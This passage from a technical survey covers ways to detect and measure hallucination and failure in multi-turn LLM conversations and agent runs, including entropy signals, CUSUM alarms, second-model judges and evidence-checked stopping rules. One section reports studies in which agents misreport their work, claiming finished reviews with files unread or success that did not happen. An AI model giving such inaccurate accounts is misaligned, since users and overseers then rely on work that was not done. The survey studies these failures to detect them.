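Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. The other models had no search and averaged between 58.8% and 85.1%. The rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 (both without reasoning) within a few months, so newer models probably do better.

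HalluHard also reports the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Under its judge's rules, a claim with a missing source also counts as unsupported, so subtracting the missing-source rate from the unsupported rate gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Real source, claim not supported | Remaining claims |
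|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |

Search removed most of the missing sources for both models. It halved the claims that a real source did not support for Opus 4.5, but these stayed at about 45 in every 100 for GPT-5.2. The developers point out that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read. A model that has only a title and a short extract can find the right paper but still guess at its contents.

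More reasoning does not reliably help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

On a separate set of 350 short questions, models were more likely to decline to answer about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up than about real but obscure ones. The developers think that an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training text for a guess to seem worthwhile, but too few for the model to guess correctly. A model that admits it has never heard of a fictitious paper may therefore still invent the findings of a real one.

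### What three turns can show

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. The developers think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, as when planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' running totals led to new ones. To test this, the developers counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions came back later.

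| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Some errors clearly persist, but about 80% to 96% of the wrong references did not reappear, so most wrong references in later turns were probably new. Even a repeated one may not have been copied from the history, since a model that invents a paper once may invent it again when asked a similar question in a new conversation. With other tasks, Şenol and Li and colleagues blanked the first answer and asked the follow-up again. That comparison would separate the two explanations, but HalluHard does not include it.

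The model playing the user has to ask something specific that builds on the discussion, so later questions may also call for more obscure facts, which are hard for models anyway. In coding, the rate fell as the conversation went on. Those conversations start with a request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which leaves less for the model to invent. Narrower questions may therefore lower the rate when the material is already in the conversation, but raise it when the answer depends on a detail that few texts contain.

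HalluHard could also miss the kind of propagation in the tenant's conversation. It extracts only claims attached to a citation, so it would check the 30 days in the first answer, but not the May 31 deadline or the interest unless the model cited the statute again. The repeated references it measures are therefore only part of the effect a false claim can have. Three turns are also too few to tell whether the rate would keep rising or level off.

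### Claims that the work is finished

An agent's report that it has finished a task is also a claim, and the user's next request usually assumes it is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Runs that overclaimed were more likely to miss planted defects than runs that opened every file.

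Unfaithful reports by coding agents often contain a true statement that proves less than the agent concludes from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it classified (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a branch in the main repository, and the user's pull request was tracking a branch in another copy of the project, so the changes never reached the pull request. In 56 cases, the agent treated an intermediate step or a limited check as proof that the whole task had succeeded.

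Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check claims of success first.

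### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a rule that requires an agent to prove it has finished. A program checks the evidence and decides whether the agent may declare the task complete.

Before the run, someone writes a *contract* that lists the answers the task requires, the entities and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. During the run, the software records every tool result as a *receipt*. To finish, the agent submits a *certificate* that gives each answer, the receipts it comes from and the calculation that connects them. The software checks that no answer is missing, that every receipt exists and comes from a successful call, and that the receipts cover the required entities and dates. Finally, it repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent is told which kind of check failed and has to continue.

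Suppose an agent has to find how much more shop A sold than shop B in March. The tools return 1,240 for A and 1,010 for B, and the agent submits 230 with both receipts and the operation "difference". The program subtracts, gets 230 and lets the agent stop. It would reject an answer of 320, and would also reject 230 if the receipt for shop B came from February.

In a first test on 288 fixed records with planted faults, the program wrongly approved none, while a critic taken from existing software approved 252. Liu designed the faults to match the program's checks, so this result was expected. The test still shows which checks mattered, because all 36 records with an altered final value passed when Liu removed the recalculation.

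The second test let agents act on the decision. Liu ran 24 synthetic tasks from two starting points under four stopping rules, repeating each combination three times, for 576 runs. The record already supported the answer at one starting point, while at the other it lacked something the agent could still get. The agent could make at most four decisions and three further tool calls. The main analysis excluded two tasks that tested a different kind of fault, leaving 528 runs, 132 under each rule.

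| Stopping rule | Unfinished runs that stopped without support (of 66) | Finished runs wrongly held up (of 66) | Completions with support (of 132) | Average decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 | 1.02 |
| The same critic with its recovery routine | 40 | 0 | 92 | 1.09 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence rule | 0 | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

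The strict evidence rule did not reduce the amount of useful work. It produced 97 supported completions, compared with 92 for the critic with its recovery routine, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to nine percentage points in the rule's favor. By contrast, the language model that read the full record stopped 21 of 66 good runs from finishing when they should have. Each run under the evidence rule took 0.90 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds than with the critic and its recovery routine, and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

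The rule does not make an agent able to finish. All 66 runs that started with enough evidence were accepted, so 31 of the 66 that started without enough must have reached a supported answer. The other 35 never did, but the user at least knows they are incomplete.

Liu's tasks have short answers and clean data, and a person or program has to know in advance what a complete answer contains. The contract, which lists these requirements, can omit one, and a certificate can be consistent even when it relies on a false record. A request for a market analysis or a legal opinion has no such list, so the check has to start from the claims the model makes.

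### Tracing new claims at each turn

For an open-ended conversation, a practical measure is the share of new claims in each turn that can be traced to a source, a tool result or something the user said:

traced share = new claims with support / all new claims

If the tenant's letter contains eight new claims, of which four come from the tenant's messages, three come from the statute and one has no source, its traced share is 87.5%. Claims that the model derives from earlier ones need another rule, because the result of a correct calculation is still unsupported if it uses an unsupported number. The May 31 deadline should count as traced only if the move-out date and the 30-day limit are both traced. The software therefore has to record which claims each new one depends on.

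A high share of supported claims can be misleading when many claims depend on one. The letter might get the address, the amount and the date of moving out right and still fail because of the 30-day claim. HalluHard scored claims without following the conversations to a final result, so its results don't show how low the share has to fall before a run is likely to fail.

Checking every turn takes a lot of computation, and the checker also makes mistakes. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker on 115 conversations, each about seven turns long, between legal experts and a chatbot for consumer complaints in India. At every turn, the checker retrieved twice as many documents as the chatbot had used, summarized the earlier conversation, listed suspicious statements and discarded the minor ones. The checker used about 2.52 times as many tokens as the chatbot.

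With GPT-4o-mini, the checker found 94% of the unsupported statements, but only 54% of its flags were correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 81% and 55%. The 94% and 81% may be too high, because the human reviewers looked for missed errors while reading the checker's own output. Both models are small and date from 2024, and a stronger one would probably raise fewer false flags. Some mistakes came from how a source was defined. In one case, the checker flagged an email address that the user had typed earlier in the conversation, because it was not in the legal documents.

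Methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from repeated samples, covered in the next section, need no documents, but they can miss an unsupported claim if the model repeats it in every sample. Checking claims against documents takes less work if each claim is checked only when something is about to depend on it. In the tenant's case, that means looking up the 30-day figure once, before the model writes the letter.

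## Warning signs that can be computed while the conversation runs

A monitor can check claims against documents only when the documents are available. In most conversations, no one present knows the right answer, so the monitor has to rely on signs that tend to accompany failure, such as repeated answers that disagree or a user who asks the same question again. The model's answers can be wrong even when none of these signs appear.

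### From telephone systems to breakdown detection

Before large language models, companies with automated telephone lines already needed to know when to pass a caller to a person, and the caller's behavior was often the clearest sign. BETOLD is a collection of service calls from 2022. According to *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025), about 33% of its calls count as breakdowns, meaning that a frustrated user hung up early or asked for a human.

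The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge was a series of competitions to predict when a chatbot's reply would derail an open-ended conversation. For the fifth edition, in 2020, 15 to 30 people outside the conversation labelled each turn. According to *ChatChecker* (2025), a reply is a *breakdown* if the conversation is difficult to continue at all, a *possible breakdown* if it is difficult to continue smoothly, and otherwise not a breakdown.

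*Improving Dialogue Breakdown Detection with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes a competition entry that beat the next best by 12% in accuracy. Its developers had further trained a language model on Reddit conversations. ChatChecker uses no such training and instead prompts GPT-4o with text that includes a list of typical chatbot errors.

These labels suited chatbots that wandered off topic or ignored the question. They are less useful for current models, because a conversation can easily continue after a fluent wrong answer. In the tenant's conversation about the deposit, an observer who did not know the statute would have had no reason to mark a breakdown.

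### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. The model answers correctly with KRAS G12C on one attempt and answers KRAS G12D on another.

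Their method asks the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The *semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. A more exact version weights the answers by the model's probabilities. If six of ten answers give the landlord 30 days, three give 60 and one gives 21, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give 30 days, the entropy is zero.

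Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an AUC of 0.790 for spotting wrong answers, against 0.691 for entropy computed without the grouping. The models tested, such as Llama 2, date from 2023. The grouping can also go wrong. In one case, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

A more serious weakness is that consistent errors look like knowledge. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five wrong answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar made the same point in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the model's uncertainty about individual tokens because the two detect different failures. Consistently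 confident wrong answers are still hard to find.

A long conversation probably makes such errors more common, because every sample is generated from the same history. If an earlier reply says 30 days, ten new samples are likely to repeat it. Their agreement then measures how strongly the history influences the answer, rather than whether the answer is right.

Confidence can also rise just because the conversation gets longer. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models from 2024 guess an object or a city from clues that arrived one per turn. At some turns, they replaced the clue with an empty exchange such as "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." In the city game, the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to its own answer being true rose from 74% to 85% after an empty exchange. Agreement among repeated samples was steadier,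 but for the same model it still rose from 39% to 44% in the object game.

Asking whether the clues were sufficient to rule out every other answer worked better. In the city game, the probability Llama 3.1 70B gave to the clues being sufficient fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange. The question suits guessing games, where each clue removes candidates, but it is harder to apply to a contract or a travel plan, which has no single correct version.

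### Token probabilities

*Token entropy* applies the same formula to the model's probabilities for the next token. It is high when many tokens are about equally likely and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Measuring it requires almost no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities, but not every provider shows them to users. A later section covers a method that restarts a conversation when token entropy jumps.

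These probabilities can mislead when a user pushes back. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer factual questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers. On trivia questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 6 to 26 percentage points. Across three sets of questions, the answer had changed from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose.

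Token entropy can also react too late. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied single replies in which a small open model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They set each alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy replies would trigger it, and measured whether the alarm came before or after the loop began. For the model Apertus 8B, the first alarm from token entropy typically came 536 tokens after the loop began. Only 11% of first alarms came before the loop, compared with 25% expected for alarms placed at random. Entropy drops only once the loop is under way, because the model then assigns a very high probability to the next token.

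Simple classifiers that read the model's activations did better. They warned before more than half of the loops in Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but fewer than 40% in Mistral 7B. Like the Assistant Axis, they require access to the model's internals.

De Negri and colleagues also caution that a rule with a high AUC may not detect loops early. A rule that only checked whether a reply had reached the length limit had an AUC of about 0.999 for all three models, since every looping reply reaches the limit and few healthy ones do. But it fires on the last token, so it could not have given any advance warning.

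### Contradictions and distance from the goal

A monitor can look for contradictions by using a model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. It can compare consecutive steps within a reply, or a new reply with older ones. This method needs only the text, but a consistent reply can still be wrong. In Kawada's puzzles, nearly all the remaining errors were answers that broke a condition in a consistent record. Finding those errors required a program that could test each answer against the conditions.

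Another approach measures how far the conversation has moved from what the user asked for. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the tested model describes at each turn what it thinks the user wants, and the software compares the embedding of this description with that of the user's true intention. The simulated user supplies that intention, but in a real conversation the software would have only what the user has written.

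*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, builds a more elaborate version, the *Intent Drift Score*, from signals about meaning, structure and timing. The score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings of drift and registered drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE. Those two measures count the words that a text shares with a reference text and were designed for translations and summaries, so beating them at this job is a modest achievement. The correlation also doesn't show how well the score predicts a failed task. By design, the score changes in only one direction as a conversation grows, so it would be a poor guide to whether a conversation has recovered.

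The user's goal can also change for good reasons. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared conversations in which the user's goal changed with equally long ones in which the user stated the final request at the start and then only confirmed it. Models scored 0.778 when they got the request in a single message, 0.734 when it stayed the same throughout the conversation, and 0.469 when the goal changed.

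A monitor that measures distance from the first request might predict failure fairly well, but only because models have trouble when users change their minds. It would raise the same alarm when a model followed the change correctly. To avoid these false alarms, the monitor has to update the goal, which requires a model that can recognize what the user now wants. In the experiment by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recognized this correctly only 82% of the time after two changes of task.

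### A second model that reads along

A separate model can read the conversation so far and estimate how likely it is to fail. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges on customer support, appointment bookings, attempts to persuade people to donate, and two kinds of agent task. With the best judge for each dataset and the best threshold, accuracy ranged from 72% on the donation chats to 97% on the easier agent tasks. These figures don't account for how late the verdict came. Each GPT-5.2 verdict took three to four seconds and cost one to three cents, so checking every turn of a forty-turn conversation would cost 40 cents to $1.20.

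Early in a failing conversation, the judge may have little evidence to use. Baidya and colleagues had the same three models reread complete failed runs and rate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of the turns got a high rating, and the first of them came 59% to 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern. These ratings rely on hindsight, so they do not prove that the earlier turns held no usable clue. But a monitor that averages over all turns will dilute the signal from the few that matter. For this reason, Baidya and colleagues trained a much smaller and cheaper monitor on the outcomes of past runs, which the next section describes.

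A judging model can also share the mistakes of the model it judges. If neither knows the statute, both may accept the 30 days.

### What users do when something is wrong

Users react to bad answers, and their reactions are free to collect. Software can detect rephrased questions by comparing the embeddings of the user's successive messages, search for complaints, and record when the user asks to speak to a person or leaves the conversation.

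User reactions such as rephrasing a question or leaving mid-conversation can reveal a bad reply only after the user notices it. A user may also rephrase because they thought of a better wording, or leave because they got what they wanted. BETOLD includes hanging up in its definition of failure, so a monitor trained on it learns to predict frustration. Such a monitor can miss the tenant who trusts the wrong deadline, because the tenant has no reason to be frustrated until the landlord replies.

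### A score that forecasts defects within three turns

If conversations got visibly worse before they failed, a monitor could combine such signals into a warning. Two studies from 2026 tested this idea and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala measures how the quality of a model's replies has changed over recent turns. A small classifier, trained on 1,158 labelled replies, estimates the chance that a new reply fails each of seven criteria, including relevance, justification, internal consistency and completeness. It uses the words and short phrases in the message and the reply, and does not check facts. The sum of the seven probabilities is the expected number of failed criteria, *f*.

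The *instability score* combines three quantities:

- how far the average of *f* over the last three turns or so exceeds its average over the last ten,
- the longest recent run of turns with a high *f*,
- the largest recent rise in the chance of failing any single criterion.

Suppose *f* was 1 for seven turns and 3 for the next three. The recent average is 3 and the ten-turn average is 1.6, so the first quantity is 1.4.

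Pendyala applied the score to conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from a public collection. To identify failures, Pendyala used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each transcript and mark replies with a serious defect, such as an invented fact, a contradiction or a missing answer. Human reviewers accepted 96% of its labels in a sample of 250 replies.

The score had an AUC of 0.806 for predicting a failure within the next three turns. When Pendyala divided the turns into three levels of risk, a failure followed within three turns after 38.2% of turns at the lowest level and 89.2% at the highest.

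The ratios were smaller on conversations that were not used to build the score. They ranged from 1.25 to 1.36 in one set, from about 1.5 to 1.7 in a second, and from 1.19 to 1.27 in a third, where the score did not significantly predict failure at the next turn. Pendyala gives no AUC for these sets, so the 0.806 comes from the most favorable data.

Some conversations may be worse than others throughout. To rule this out as the explanation, Pendyala compared the five turns before each failure with the five turns before those. Instability was 0.072 higher just before the failure. This difference was statistically significant but very small compared with the score's standard deviation, which is at least 1 on the training data by construction. The main conversations also averaged only about six turns. In the first few turns, the short and long averages cover the same replies, so two of the three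 quantities are zero. The score therefore has little time to register a change in most of these conversations.

### A collapse that the usual signals missed

Şenol, whose shorter experiment on removing a model's replies came up earlier, also studied 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reports events and asks a question about the current state of a budget, a warehouse, a laboratory or a project. For example, the user might report in turn 7 that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and ask in turn 8 how many crates of it the warehouse now holds. A program computes the exact answer to each question.

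Questions might get harder as a conversation goes on, so Şenol first used single questions to measure how difficult each type was for each model. The difficulty stayed the same throughout 12 of the 30 conversations per model and changed at set points in the other 18, for instance from easy to hard at turn 51.

The models answered every question under two conditions. In one, they read the full history. In the other, they read only the new message and a *verified state summary*, which is an exact list of the current figures from the program that computed the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

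| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 25 | 9 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60 | 31 | 11 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | 31 | 8 | 71 |

In the conversations that stayed easy, the models answered 10% to 14% of questions correctly after turn 20 with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary, so harder questions cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

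The summary shortens the input (at turn 100, from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred), removes the model's earlier replies, and keeps track of the conversation so that the model doesn't have to. The study doesn't show which of these changes helps most. A summary that the model wrote itself would probably help less.

Şenol also computed several signals that can be measured without knowing the right answer. *Consistency* measures how much the final answers of three samples agree. *Coherence* is one minus the average probability that consecutive steps of a reply contradict each other. *Stability* measures how similar the text of the three samples is. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1.

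| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero, while coherence barely changed and stability rose. Consistency fell too, but mostly after accuracy had already dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, it rose while accuracy halved. A model that has adopted a wrong stock figure can reason from it correctly and get the same wrong result every time. An operator watching these signals would have thought the conversation was going well throughout.

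### Why the two studies disagree

The studies define failure differently. Pendyala's classifier flags replies that seem irrelevant, badly justified or incomplete, and Gemini's labels include many of the same faults, so the result mainly shows that replies with visible faults tend to follow others like them. In Şenol's study, a reply fails if its number is wrong, however well it reads. Pendyala left factual accuracy out of the classifier because checking it requires outside knowledge, so a wrong but well-explained stock count would barely change the instability score.

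Failure was also very common in Pendyala's data, where Gemini found a defect in 41% to 49% of replies. This partly explains why alarms at the highest level of risk were right 89.2% of the time. The odds of failure at that level were about 13 times those at the lowest level. If the same ratio held in a product where only 3% of low-risk turns lead to a failure, about 29% of alarms at the highest level would be right. Pendyala did not choose an alarm threshold to meet a limit on false alarms, whereas Şenol counted a signal as a warning only if it met such a limit, came before the fall in accuracy and worked across models.

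Neither study used models that are strong today. Pendyala's conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newest model in Şenol's main experiment is from 2025. Şenol left out Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. Şenol did not compute semantic entropy or token entropy, and has consistency and stability data over all 100 turns only for GPT-4o-mini.

Both results can therefore be true. Visible defects may come in clusters that a monitor can forecast, while errors in a long calculation do not show in the style of the reply. Running Pendyala's score on Şenol's conversations would test this.

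### How CUSUM turns scores into an alarm

A single low score means little, because scores vary from turn to turn. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954 for quality control in factories. *CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* − *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the score at turn *t*, *μ* is its normal level, and *k* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Scores near the normal level bring *S* back toward zero, so the effect of old shortfalls fades.

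Suppose the normal level is 0.8, the allowance is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, and five turns score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The sum after each turn is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so the alarm goes off at the fifth turn. An alarm that required a single score below 0.4 would not have gone off.

To choose *h*, Şenol ran CUSUM and four similar detectors on conversations of constant difficulty and looked for the most sensitive threshold that raised an alarm in at most 5% of them. With the full history, in most setups no threshold for accuracy met this limit, because accuracy fell from the first turns even in these conversations, which were supposed to define normal behavior. Using the other signals, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

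Şenol then used the conversations with the state summary, where accuracy fell only when the questions became harder. CUSUM applied to accuracy itself detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of these conversations for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 (Llama) and 3 (Gemma) of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

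The monitor performed poorly partly because it averaged over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected most of the changes when it could track accuracy directly. When it tracked coherence instead, it detected only 18 of 54 changes across the three models, and usually later than with accuracy.

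CUSUM can be much faster when the score is informative and the failure starts abruptly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect where unsupported content starts in a text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the theoretical minimum delay on its test data is about 1.3 tokens, and its best detector took roughly ten times that. Most of the gain over simpler detectors came from scoring each token better rather than from combining the scores better.

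### How small a drop one conversation can reveal

Even with a perfect signal, detecting a drop in accuracy requires enough turns. Suppose a monitor could check whether each answer was right, and pooled the last *W* turns of *m* conversations, for a total of *n* = *mW* answers. Let *p*₀ be the chance of a right answer before the drop and *p*₁ = *p*₀ − *δ* the chance afterwards.

The share of right answers among the *n* varies by chance, with a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, where *σ* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). This puts two demands on the alarm line:

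1. To limit false alarms to a probability *α*, the line must lie *z*_α *σ*₀/√*n* below *p*₀. For 5%, *z*_α is 1.645.
2. To catch a real drop with probability *β*, the line must lie at least *z*_β *σ*₁/√*n* above *p*₁. For 80%, *z*_β is 0.842.

Both are possible only if *p*₀ and *p*₁ are at least as far apart as the two distances together:

*δ* ≥ (*z*_α *σ*₀ + *z*_β *σ*₁) / √(*mW*)

For a model that normally gets 80% right and a window of 20 turns, *σ*₀ = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Because *σ*₁ depends on *δ*, we find *δ* by trial and error. With *δ* = 0.24, *p*₁ is 0.56 and *σ*₁ is 0.496, and the right-hand side is (0.658 + 0.418) / 4.47 = 0.24. Accuracy in one conversation therefore has to fall from 80% to 56% before the monitor can detect the drop reliably. Six conversations give 120 turns, so the divisor rises to √120 = 10.95 and the smallest detectable drop is about 0.10.

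The limits are higher in practice because the formula assumes that the monitor tests only once and that the answers are independent. If it tests after every turn from 34 to 100 while keeping false alarms at 5% overall, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy rises to 0.38 for a single conversation and 0.15 for six pooled conversations. In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, the drops had to be about 0.5 and 0.2. The scheduled changes in the study lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3.

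This explains why the detectors missed many of the scheduled changes even when they had access to the accuracy scores. It does not explain why the coherence and stability scores hardly fell, or even rose, when accuracy dropped by half a point on the same scale.

Pooling helps the company that runs a chatbot more than the person using it. If answers get worse around turn 34 in many similar conversations, the company can change the product, but the pooled figure does not identify which of the six pooled conversations to stop. Pooling also makes the false-alarm rate harder to measure, because it leaves fewer examples of normal behavior. Şenol had only two pooled groups of unchanged conversations per model. Even if neither raised an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

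### Asking again without the history

Most of these signals come from replies that share the same history. To check whether that history is distorting an answer, a monitor can send the current question to a new copy of the model, along with the user's earlier messages or a record of the facts, but without the model's earlier replies. If the two answers differ, something in the history is affecting the result.

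Şenol recommends this comparison but did not test it as an alarm. The shorter experiment on math problems gives a rough estimate of how well it would have worked. Across the three models, 67 of 144 runs with the full history ended in a wrong answer, and in 34 of those the copy without the model's replies was right. A monitor that flagged every difference between the final answers would have caught at least those 34 failures and wrongly flagged 5 of the 77 successful runs. For GPT-4o-mini alone, it would have caught at least 12 of 15 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 33 successes.

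This check finds the error only when the final answer arrives, but still in time to keep the user from acting on it. Şenol also tested for an earlier warning by comparing, before the last turn, whether each copy was ready to answer or still asking for information. This comparison predicted one copy's lag at the end only modestly (AUC 0.627), and it mostly detected delays that had already begun.

Each comparison requires generating at least one extra reply. It misses mistakes that both copies make, for instance because the user supplied a wrong figure or the model never learned the rule. A difference between the answers also does not show which one is better. On those math problems the copy without the replies was usually right, but in the programming tasks of Li and colleagues, removing the replies lowered the scores. The comparison also doesn't work for a request such as "make the second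 paragraph shorter", which makes no sense without the reply it refers to.

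## Stopping runs that will fail without stopping those that will succeed

After a monitor scores a run, someone has to decide whether to continue it. Most research on this decision uses agents that repair software or play text games, because a program can check at the end whether they succeeded. Researchers usually use records of finished runs to calculate what stopping early would have saved.

### When stopping pays

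Let *V* be the monetary value of a success and *k* the cost of finishing the current run. *k* excludes money already spent, because stopping won't bring it back. *C* is again the probability that the run succeeds if it continues, so continuing is worth *CV* − *k* on average. If the only alternative is to give up, which is worth nothing, the run should stop when *C* is below *k*/*V*.

If a new run is possible, it succeeds with probability *R* and costs *k*_R. The current run should then stop when

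*CV* − *k* < *RV* − *k*_R, or equivalently *C* < *R* − (*k*_R − *k*)/*V*

When a success is worth far more than either run costs, the last term is close to zero and the rule becomes *C* < *R*, which is the definition of an unrecoverable run.

Suppose a success is worth $3 and finishing the current run costs $1. If the only alternative is giving up, the run should stop when its chance of success is below 33%. If the user can instead start a new run that costs $1.50 and succeeds 70% of the time, restarting is worth 60 cents on average after costs, so the current run should stop when its chance is below 53%. A run with a 45% chance should therefore continue if the alternative is giving up, but not if the user can restart.

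A monitor doesn't know *C*. It raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold, and the value of its alarms depends on the *base rate*, the share of runs that would fail anyway. Call this share *b*. Let *h* be the failure capture, *f* the share of good runs that the monitor stops, *s* the cost saved by stopping a run, and *m* the monitoring cost per run. If stopping means giving up, the average gain per run is

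*bhs* − (1 − *b*)*f*(*V* − *s*) − *m*

The invented monitor in the first section caught 70% of failures and stopped 10% of good runs. With *V* = $3, *s* = $1 and *m* = 5 cents, it gains 11 cents per run when 40% of runs fail, and 18% of the runs it stops would have succeeded. When only 10% of runs fail, it loses 16 cents per run, and 56% of the runs it stops would have succeeded, even though it distinguishes failing runs from good ones equally well in both cases.

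### Asking the agent itself

The simplest monitor is the agent's own model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, June 2026) recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software repair and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or answer that success within the budget was impossible.

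Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, where this rule would have stopped 124 of 215 failed runs, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, where it would have stopped 62 of 169.

The models usually detected failure late. On failed runs, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Savings were near zero on the search questions, which take few turns, and largest on software repair and the warehouse task, where Lin and colleagues had deliberately set half the targets out of reach. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn.

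The paper's false-abort rates are per check, so they look lower than the rates for whole runs would. Opus wrongly returned "impossible" on 50 of 2,234 checks on successful runs, or 2.2%. If a run has ten checks and the errors are independent, that rate stops 20% of good runs. Errors tend to fall on the same runs, so the loss is probably smaller, but the drop in the success rate is still a better measure than the per-check rate.

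### Probes that read activations

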